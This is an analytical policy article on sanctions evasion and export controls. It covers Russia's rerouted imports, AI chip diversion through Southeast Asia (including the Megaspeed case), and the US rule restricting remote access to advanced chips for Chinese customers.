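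India is the clearest example of the effect of US pressure. In 2023 Russia imported between $1 million and $10 million a month from India in a group of goods that includes electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. By June 2024 monthly imports had reached $69 million. In July a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to the Indian banks' association with a thinly veiled warning. Imports still rose to $137 million in August, perhaps because shipments were already on their way, and then fell to $7 million in September.

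Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the American threat, and to a lesser extent to the two governments' efforts to balance their trade. The timing supports this explanation, but the fall may be smaller than it looks, because the threat also gave traders a reason to hide their business with Russia. Goods that moved to an unrecorded route would also disappear from these figures.

The threat also had wider effects. Astrov found in August 2024 that payment difficulties were holding down Russia's imports despite strong domestic demand. Chupilkin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that banks matter. European exporters rerouted much less of their trade in products usually sold on letters of credit than in products that seldom need such finance. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the seller, a second bank often guarantees that promise, and both banks check the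 parties.

China, the largest supplier, seems to have reacted less. Chinese firms would probably have charged more if they had suddenly seen much more risk in selling to Russia, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium after the order.

Russian buyers have also found other ways to pay. The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan* reports that a company called A7 created a digital token pegged to the ruble and, with related firms, helps Russian businesses make international payments. A Kyrgyz firm issues the token.

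### What the EU has tried

The EU lacked the leverage over banks that the dollar gives the United States, so it began with its own exporters. Since March 2024, they have had to include a clause in many contracts for sensitive goods forbidding the buyer to re-export them to Russia. The clause gives exporters grounds to question buyers and cancel contracts, but a dealer willing to forge an end-user certificate will probably sign it too. The EU adopted the requirement in December 2023, the same month as Biden's order, so their effects are hard to separate in the trade figures.

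In June 2023, the EU also created a stronger tool, which lets it ban exports of specified goods to an entire third country. The European Commission called it a last resort, and the EU first used it on 23 April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), Kyrgyzstan had persistently failed to stop machine tools and telecommunications equipment from going on to Russia, where factories used them to make drones and missiles. EU firms may no longer sell computer-controlled machine tools or radios to Kyrgyzstan.

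EU exports of these goods to Kyrgyzstan in the first ten months of 2025 were nearly 800 percent above their pre-invasion level, and Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia were up by about 1,200 percent, according to draft EU documents seen by RFE/RL and reported in *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules*. Percentages like these can come from a small base, and the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, called the goods a tiny share of Kyrgyz trade. He argued that even small volumes of cheap components matter for drones, and that Kyrgyzstan would lose nothing by stopping the trade, according to 24.KG's *EU Sanctions Envoy in Bishkek*.

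Rerouting as a whole was large for the countries involved, though O'Sullivan may be right about machine tools and radios. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the extra trade from Western countries in 2022 equaled 8 to 11 percent of GDP in Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. If local firms kept ten cents of each dollar, their share would be worth about 1 percent of GDP, and less if half of the goods never left Russia.

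Kyrgyzstan's foreign ministry expressed regret and accused the EU of double standards because the two sides were still negotiating, according to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026). A senior Kyrgyz official told The Insider that the government was ready to act against companies supplying Russia. The Kremlin's spokesman defended re-export as a legitimate way for Kyrgyzstan to pursue its national interests, according to the Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion* (2026).

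When a whole category of goods is banned, no one has to prove who is behind each company. The Insider found, for example, that the founders of a Kyrgyz importer of Czech machine tools and of its Russian partner had competed on the same fishing team, which a licensing officer would be unlikely to discover. But the ban also stops honest Kyrgyz workshops from buying European machine tools, and traders may move to a neighboring country. Some flows of high-priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan also increased in 2025, according to a study described in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*, although O'Sullivan has praised Kazakhstan for its significant measures. KSE's figures end in late 2025, so they can't yet show whether the ban on Kyrgyzstan worked.

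The EU has kept adding names to its lists, and its July 2026 package put trade restrictions on 27 companies and other bodies outside Russia, including 14 in China and three in Kyrgyzstan (European Commission, 2026). China responded with countersanctions, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Foreign trade law update* (2026). The same package lets the EU bar its firms from dealing with any crypto provider in a country that systematically fails to prevent sanctions evasion. In November the Commission proposed such a ban for Kyrgyzstan, but all 27 member states would have to approve it, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЄС готує «удар» по схемі обходу Росією санкцій через Киргизстан*.

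### Would AI servers follow the same pattern?

Russia's $12.5 billion of high-priority imports in 2023 came in more than a million transactions, averaging about $12,000 each. Hilgenstock and colleagues conclude that governments could not investigate them all. The order for 27 AI servers in the Lui indictment was worth $7.6 million, about as much as 600 average transactions. An official or manufacturer could spend several days investigating an order of that size.

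Microchips are also easier than AI servers to hide among lawful sales. Russia took an almost negligible share of Western exports of high-priority goods even before the invasion, so the amount it needs would hardly show in a busy distributor's sales totals. AI servers come from relatively few manufacturers, and a buyer who wants to train large models needs thousands of AI chips. But each server is valuable enough to pay for a more elaborate deception, such as building thousands of dummies, which would not be worthwhile for ten-dollar microchips.

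Russia's supply recovered mainly because China could make much of what Russia needed and was willing to sell it. The largest difference in China's case is that it has no outside supplier of that size for advanced AI chips, so it has to rely on its own industry and on chips that pass through other countries. Russia's overall recovery is therefore a poor guide to how well China could replace lost Nvidia chips. Hong Kong's resale of Western processors to Russia is a closer parallel. It was still going on in 2025, although it brought Russia less than the direct trade had.

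Pressure on banks might work better for servers than for microchips, because payments for servers are fewer and much larger. It would also fall mostly on banks in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which, like India's banks, would lose a great deal if they could no longer pay in dollars. But a bank can refuse a payment only if something about it looks wrong, and the payments in the Super Micro case would have looked ordinary.

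## How did Southeast Asia become a route for AI chips to China?

Before November 2026, most companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy AI servers without an American license, so a bank that handled a payment for servers there was usually handling a legal purchase. Smugglers had little need to look for weaknesses in Malaysian law, because American rules placed so few requirements on Malaysian buyers.

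### Where the United States required a license

On 7 October 2022, BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips, which covered exports of advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. The controls depended on where the goods were going, so a seller generally needed a license to send an H100 to a company in Shanghai but could send the same chip to that company's subsidiary in Singapore without one.

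A year later BIS updated these controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a license for any customer headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, wherever the customer was located. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

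The update also required a license for exports to more than 40 other countries, which BIS took from existing country groups. As a result, exports to Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar now needed a license, while exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia still did not.

This may help to explain why the alleged chip routes ran through countries with fairly good export-control systems and avoided those with almost none. An exporter sending H100s to Phnom Penh had to apply to BIS and name the customer, while one sending them to Kuala Lumpur needed only a plausible-looking customer. But the license-free countries also have the big airports and data centers, so it's hard to say how much the American rules contributed. C4ADS's shipping records include restricted chips that went through Vietnam, so the license requirement did not keep smugglers away altogether.

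### The limits BIS dropped

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with terms that depended on the country's tier. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies could go on buying fairly freely. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Everyone else, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, was in the middle, where most buyers would share a national limit of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country's limit was

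790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of processors in the first four months of 2025, enough to buy about 258,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or five times the rule's three-year limit. Some of these processors were probably for assembly plants that export servers, or for large cloud companies that could have obtained separate authorizations. Even so, a local company could hardly have bought tens of thousands of chips under the rule without BIS examining it first.

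The rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per customer, which would have favored schemes that used several small buyers. BIS could have caught some of these schemes by comparing the buyers' owners and delivery addresses.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration argued that the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with middle-tier countries, and it promised a replacement. The next license requirement for Singapore and Malaysia came eighteen months later, in November 2026.

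Nothing changed in May 2025 for most buyers in those two countries, because they had never needed a license. But American officials already knew about the risk and had written a limit to address it. The administration had reasons to wait, since licensing also delays honest buyers and it wanted other countries to build their data centers with American rather than Chinese chips. But it could have required licenses for a few high-risk countries in 2025, as it eventually did, without reviving the whole system of tiers.

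### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, exporters wondered whether the 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents had lapsed too, according to CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring. BIS had meant to keep that requirement, which began as a control on the end user. But in January 2025 it had moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a different section of its regulations, where it became part of the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

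The doubt applied only to the stronger chips. BIS had not moved the requirement for the weaker ones, so a seller clearly needed a license to send a mid-range AI chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but might not know whether it needed one for an H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered the question more than a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on 31 May 2026. BIS explained that sellers had needed a license for these customers since November 2023 and still did. It had agreed to overlook only the requirements that the Diffusion Rule added, and this one was older.

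If that is right, a company that sold H100s without a license to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary in August 2025 broke the law, even if it believed the requirement no longer applied. The guidance refers sellers to the procedure for reporting their own violations. But BIS also told genuine data-center operators that they could keep using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice", so a subsidiary that bought servers during the confusion could apparently keep running them.

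The headquarters test has limits even when everyone understands it. If a Chinese group owns a company in Singapore, sales to that company need a license. If a former manager of the group owns the company and runs it from Singapore, sales to it generally did not need a license before November 2026, even if all its customers were Chinese. CM Trade Law advises sellers to find out who ultimately owns each buyer, which can be difficult with a private company.

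### Who was behind Megaspeed?

Much of the public evidence on diversion concerns chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It started in 2015 as 7Road International and, according to Bloomberg, is a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces its ownership through company records. The company took its present name in March 2023, the same month Huang Le Limited became its owner. That November, ownership passed to Swiftdata, a newly created Singapore company.

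The records list Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023. But when American agents visited the company in June 2025, they interviewed her as its chief executive, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Megaspeed says she left that August. A supplier that checked only the list of directors would not have learned that she was still at the company.

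A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there. This proves little, because many holding companies have no office of their own, but it would have been a reason to ask more questions of a buyer this large. By Bloomberg's count, the group had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 and was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

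The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, but Reuters could not verify this. According to Outlook India, The Information also linked Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, to the network and identified the chips as H100s, H200s and some older A100s.

The price is believable because it works out to about $31,000 a chip, close to what Chinese universities paid in the procurement records that C4ADS found. The quantity is harder to explain. Even if all of the roughly 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported by November 2025 went to China, more than 100,000 others would have had to come through other companies or arrive later. That is possible, since the allegation concerns a whole network, but showing it would require evidence of those other purchases.

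### Alibaba's deposits

Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). The approvals total about $13.3 billion, nearly three times Bloomberg's import figure. That total greatly overstates what Megaspeed bought because it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals.

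Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both deposits were part of amendments to an existing agreement to supply computing power until March 2028. They come to about $3.45 million per unit, within the range sellers have charged for a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If each unit was a rack, the deposits would have covered the whole cost of the hardware, and Alibaba's subsidiary would in effect have financed it.

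Under the headquarters test, the seller would have needed a license if Apex had bought the racks itself, because Apex has a Chinese parent. If Megaspeed bought them and sold Apex the computing power, the test would have required a license only if Megaspeed also had a Chinese parent. Such a deal could be an ordinary way for a young cloud company to fund its growth, and the chips could have stayed in Southeast Asia.

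Another entry is Megaspeed's $804 million order of Nvidia hardware from an American supplier. The supplier, which should have been checking Megaspeed, has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted.

The records do not show any hardware reaching China or name the people who used the computing power. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or whether anyone obtained any licenses required. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and in November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

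### Seventeen months from inspection to blacklist

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, the month it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June, and American agents inspected the company that month with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It announced no charges against Megaspeed in its statement of 17 November 2026.

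Nvidia's list binds only Nvidia, and buyers get most AI servers from manufacturers and resellers. ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) cites American media reports that Megaspeed's business included more than $800 million of chip purchases for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. If those reports are correct, Nvidia's decision did not cut the company off from chips.

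An Entity List entry applies to anyone who sells the listed company items subject to US rules. BIS added Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, along with Swiftdata, Apex, three subsidiaries in Malaysia and one in Thailand. BIS will review license applications for all seven under a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS based the listing on the risk of diversion, a much lower standard than proof that diversion took place.

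The US blacklisted Megaspeed about two weeks after news broke of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US authorities suspect she worked for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and the attorney general has said investigators have not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that the company was still not on the list. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the Commerce Department still had to explain the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

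The delay in listing Megaspeed may have had more to do with general policy than with keeping the investigation secret. BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that the United States was also holding off on listing Chinese companies such as the AI developer DeepSeek. Investigators sometimes hold back a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since the inspection in June 2025.

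Less is known about Thailand's role. The US government has not publicly explained what Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary did. The other allegation involving Thailand is in the Super Micro case.

### What Singapore prosecutes

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that "We do not enforce America's export controls", but that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. In practice, Singapore punishes false statements that break its own laws and lets American officials check the chips.

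In March 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers from the United States. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the government said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, but it did not know their final destination. By November 2026 police had charged four people and four companies in such cases. The accused allegedly told suppliers, including Dell and Super Micro, that firms in Singapore would be the end users.

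Fraud law suits these cases because the police only have to show that someone deceived the supplier, without having to find the servers in China. But it doesn't cover a buyer who told the truth when ordering. A company that honestly orders servers for a data center in Malaysia and sends them to China a year later may not have lied in Singapore.

The investigation of Megaspeed shows a similar limit. In February 2025, police and customs officers began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. They found that Alice Huang had knowingly given the police inaccurate information, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Wong has said there were insufficient grounds to prosecute her. The investigation of the company continues,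 but some of its chips never entered Singapore, and Wong said the United States had not supplied all the information his government asked for.

Singapore's general defense also rests on where the chips go. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of Nvidia's chips were used there. Wong said his government knows exactly how data centers in Singapore use their chips, and he has invited American officials to check. That is a good answer to suspicions about those data centers, but the allegations are mostly about chips that a company in Singapore ordered for delivery elsewhere, which Singaporean inspectors can't check.

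Singapore prosecutes false end-user claims, so its refusal to enforce American rules looks like a matter of principle. Wong also said the two governments were working out a way for the United States to enforce its rules itself, which would partly make up for that refusal without changing Singaporean law.

### Malaysia's permits and seizures

Malaysia has since changed its rules, but in June 2025 its trade ministry said that Nvidia servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. The ministry was responding to reports that a Chinese company was using such servers in Malaysian data centers. It offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods that they controlled, and said that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions. In response to the same reports, China's foreign ministry said it opposed any attempt to coerce countries into limiting their cooperation with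 China.

In July, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so "US origin" presumably means chips that American controls cover, wherever they were made.

Malaysia's permit requirement matters most for goods in transit. Before July 2025, a trader could truthfully declare AI servers on a Malaysian export form and send them to China without breaking any Malaysian licensing rule. Now the trader has to apply for a permit or misdeclare the cargo, which customs officers can detect by inspecting it.

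This also weakens the case that disguised servers explain the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. For the first eighteen months of that period, Malaysian law gave smugglers little reason to declare servers as other goods when exporting them. They may have done so anyway to hide the servers from American investigators, but innocent differences in how the two countries record trade could explain more of the gap than it seems.

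In June and October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized two consignments of servers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. Goods there have not formally entered the country, so traders can store and reroute them without paying duty. The June consignment of 72 servers had arrived by air from another Asian country and was worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about $180,000 per server, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The October consignment of 30 was worth 49.5 million ringgit, or about $400,000 per server, which suggests that its servers contained newer chips or more of them.

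The five cases that customs officials link to one syndicate are worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million) in total, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. That is less than 1 percent of the trade gap. The two announced shipments add up to 102 million ringgit, so the other three were small unless the total is well above 100 million.

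The permit rule has given Malaysian officers something to enforce. Customs asked a Malaysian firm that had handled the October shipment to help with the investigation, but police had reported no arrests by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*. Seizures alone may not deter smugglers. At the black-market markups that Epoch AI estimates, and ignoring other costs, a smuggler can break even after losing a third of the shipments when selling at 1.5 times the manufacturer's price, or half when selling at double.

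## Can a country give access to restricted technology without re-exporting anything?

A Chinese company can rent computing power from AI servers in a Malaysian data center. Its engineers log in from China, send their programs and data over the internet, and get the results back the same way. The servers stay in Malaysia, and customs officers there can seize them only if someone tries to ship them. A company can also have a restricted chip made to order at a foreign factory, and an engineer who changes jobs can take knowledge of a restricted process to the new employer.

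### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export rules cover goods, software and technology, where "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. In January 2009 BIS decided that selling computing capacity over a network did not count as an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

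The same reasoning would apply to a machine tool. If a workshop in Dubai uses a German laser to cut steel for a Russian customer, it exports the cut steel to Russia but not the laser. The steel may be restricted for other reasons.

The 2009 opinion became much more important in October 2022, when Chinese companies could no longer buy the best AI chips without a license. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the voice-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who can't import the chips.

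A column in the National Law Review (2026) argues that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in large part because data centers there could serve Chinese customers with apparently little legal risk, so there was less reason to smuggle servers. This is the best answer so far to Daniel Remler's question about where all the region's chips were going. It also means that a large number of chips in Malaysia is weak evidence of diversion, because customers in China could be using them while they all remain in Malaysia.

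Renting leaves the owner of the chips with some control. An operator in Johor can close a customer's account in a minute, whereas it has no control over a server that has reached Shenzhen. But the customer keeps whatever it has already made, including a trained AI model, which it can download as a file. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced that control and has now formally removed it.

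### The 12 million threshold

BIS changed its position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licenses for five countries. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips also needs a license if they know that the chips are going to a foreign data center that serves certain customers above 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the total TPP of all the chips those customers can use. The customers are companies based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there.

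An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it is 334 chips. Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72, and by the National Law Review column's count a data center could give Chinese customers the use of four such racks but not five.

The new threshold is small for a data center. At about 10 kilowatts each, 95 servers draw roughly 1 megawatt, while BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice the new threshold every year without a license. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex paid Megaspeed deposits for 1,055 units, according to the records. If each unit was a rack, the total would be more than 200 times the threshold.

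Still, a customer with enough time could do a lot with 757 H100s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same run would take 757 chips about five months. Training a leading model in 2026 or serving one to millions of users takes far more computing power, so the threshold mostly affects those two uses.

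TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets 8,400 chip-months of computing and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,500 for a month gets only 1,500 chip-months and exceeds it.

Operators also can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. But the limit seems to apply to each data center or linked group, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. It could run a separate project at each one, but training one model across all five would be slow and difficult.

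The new control does not cover data centers in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips inside them, but it does cover an American company's data center in Malaysia. An American cloud provider could therefore serve a Chinese customer from Virginia without a license under this rule, but would need one to serve the same customer from Johor if the customer used more than 12 million TPP.

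### Who has to know the customer

A license requirement that depends on knowledge encourages sellers not to ask questions. BIS has tried to prevent this by treating a lack of information as suspicious. A seller of servers has to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data center refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale.

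The ownership check is broader than the headquarters test for the license itself. BIS wants to stop Chinese groups from avoiding the rule through spinoffs and restructurings. A Singapore company in which a Chinese group quietly kept a large stake should fail the ownership check even if it passes the headquarters test.

The rule also covers access through an intermediary. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a license is needed when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for D:5 companies. For example, if an Indonesian start-up rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Beijing, a license is needed even though the start-up is Indonesian.

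The seller sees only what the data center's operator shows it, just as Super Micro's compliance team allegedly saw only false leases and dummy servers. A front company can rent chips as easily as buy them, but a rental, unlike a single sale, keeps producing evidence. The operator gets a payment every month, can see where people log in from, and knows how many chips each account is using. An operator that looked for a hidden Chinese customer would have a reasonable chance of finding it, although the customer can disguise its location and the operator would lose revenue by exposing it.

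Data centers can also change customers after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. BIS counts this as a transfer within the country, which needs a license even though the chips have the same owner and have not moved. When no license is needed at the time of sale, the seller must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026).

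### Ninety days, and the exception for recommendations

Data centers that were already giving Chinese companies access above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS will decide applications case by case.

It is unclear what an operator would violate by missing the deadline. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and has not changed how it uses them has not exported or transferred anything since. BIS's clearest leverage is that the operator will want to buy the next generation of chips.

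BIS also exempted computing used only for commercial recommender systems, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. Recommender systems rank or suggest products and content, as on shopping sites and video apps. The exemption does not cover any system that generates new content.

The exemption protects a large lawful business, since Chinese retailers and social media companies have many users outside China. However, the same H100s that rank videos can also train a language model. To check, someone would have to look at the customer's programs or patterns of use. The operator might notice a large training run, which tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while demand for recommendations rises and falls with the time of day. But companies train recommender systems too, which makes the two uses harder to tell apart.

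BIS has also loosened its policy on direct sales to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made it possible to license sales of chips in the class of the H200. BIS expects the Chinese recipients to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so BIS would find it awkward to deny a Malaysian data center a license to rent a Chinese company chips that BIS might license for sale in Shanghai. The data-center control probably has its greatest effect on newer chips such as the B200.

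### Was it already illegal?

BIS claims that part of this business broke the law before November 2026. It bases this claim on the October 2023 update, which required a license to send advanced chips to a third country for a company headquartered in China. BIS now interprets chips sent "for" such a company to include those in a data center where the company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that it uses more than half of the computing power. It has invited anyone who violated the requirement to report themselves.

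Many lawyers disagree. Wiley says US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before the new rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says only that the older rules "arguably" did not prevent it, while Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centers "contestable". The National Law Review column mocks the idea that a ban had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing. The 2023 text did not expressly mention computing services, and BIS had left the 2009 opinion in place.

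BIS's argument is better than its critics' mockery suggests. The 2009 opinion was about the service, while the 2023 requirement was about exporting the chips. If a seller shipped 5,000 H100s to Malaysia in 2024 knowing that one Shanghai company had reserved all of them for three years, it is reasonable to say that the seller shipped them for that company. The argument is much weaker for a data center with a hundred customers, one of them a Chinese company that uses 55 percent of the capacity. A seller in 2024 could hardly have guessed that the threshold was 50 percent.

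On BIS's reading, the seller in the deal between Megaspeed and Apex, for example, needed a license if Apex was going to use more than half of the data center's computing power, even if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent. Companies that relied on the old opinion now have to decide whether to report themselves for something their lawyers may have told them was legal.

### Does BIS have the power?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Whether BIS can use the Act to restrict a service is a separate question from whether the service was already illegal.

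Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would settle the matter. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, but the Senate has not. The bill would expand BIS's authority to regulate remote access by foreign persons, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS had advocated for the bill, according to WilmerHale, apparently because it thought it needed the new power, but it now claims to have had enough power all along.

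In BIS's favor, the new control is formally a condition on hardware. BIS has long required licenses for ordinary goods when the exporter knows they will go into a missile or a nuclear plant, and the new rule requires one when the exporter knows a chip will go into a data center serving large Chinese customers. The regulations have also long defined a transfer within a country as a change in the item's end use or end user, so BIS did not need a new definition for data centers.

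The argument seems strong for new chip sales and weaker for data centers that are already running. If BIS tells an operator to get a license "to continue" a service with chips it already owns, there is no shipment or change of use for the license to cover. WilmerHale similarly doubts only whether the statute supports all aspects of the rule. The courts may not settle the question soon, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency.

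BIS's own announcement added to the uncertainty by describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce Department official, called this distancing unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report. BIS's willingness to carry out the rule matters because it still has to process the licenses and investigate the violations.

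### Chips made to order

Most chip designers don't own factories. They send a design file to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies and ships back finished dies, the small squares of silicon that make up a chip. A company barred from placing an order can have another designer submit the file. No listed item enters the foundry's country, and the dies that leave look like an ordinary customer's product.

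US officials suspect that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained chips this way. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 a version of the foreign direct product rule has required foundries that use American tools to get a license before making chips for it. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Reuters reported at the time that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. Huawei said it had not commissioned any chips from TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, but a listing requires only a finding of risk, so the claim that Sophgo was a front for Huawei remains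 an allegation.

The quantities may have been very large. Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two dies, and by 16-bit speed it does about four-fifths of what an H100 does. Two million dies could therefore make up to

2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 800,000 H100-equivalents.

This is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because some dies fail during assembly and each chip needs scarce high-speed memory. The 2 million figure also comes from unnamed officials. But even half as many dies would provide as much computing power as a very large smuggling operation, and all of them would have come from a single foundry in a place with strict export controls.

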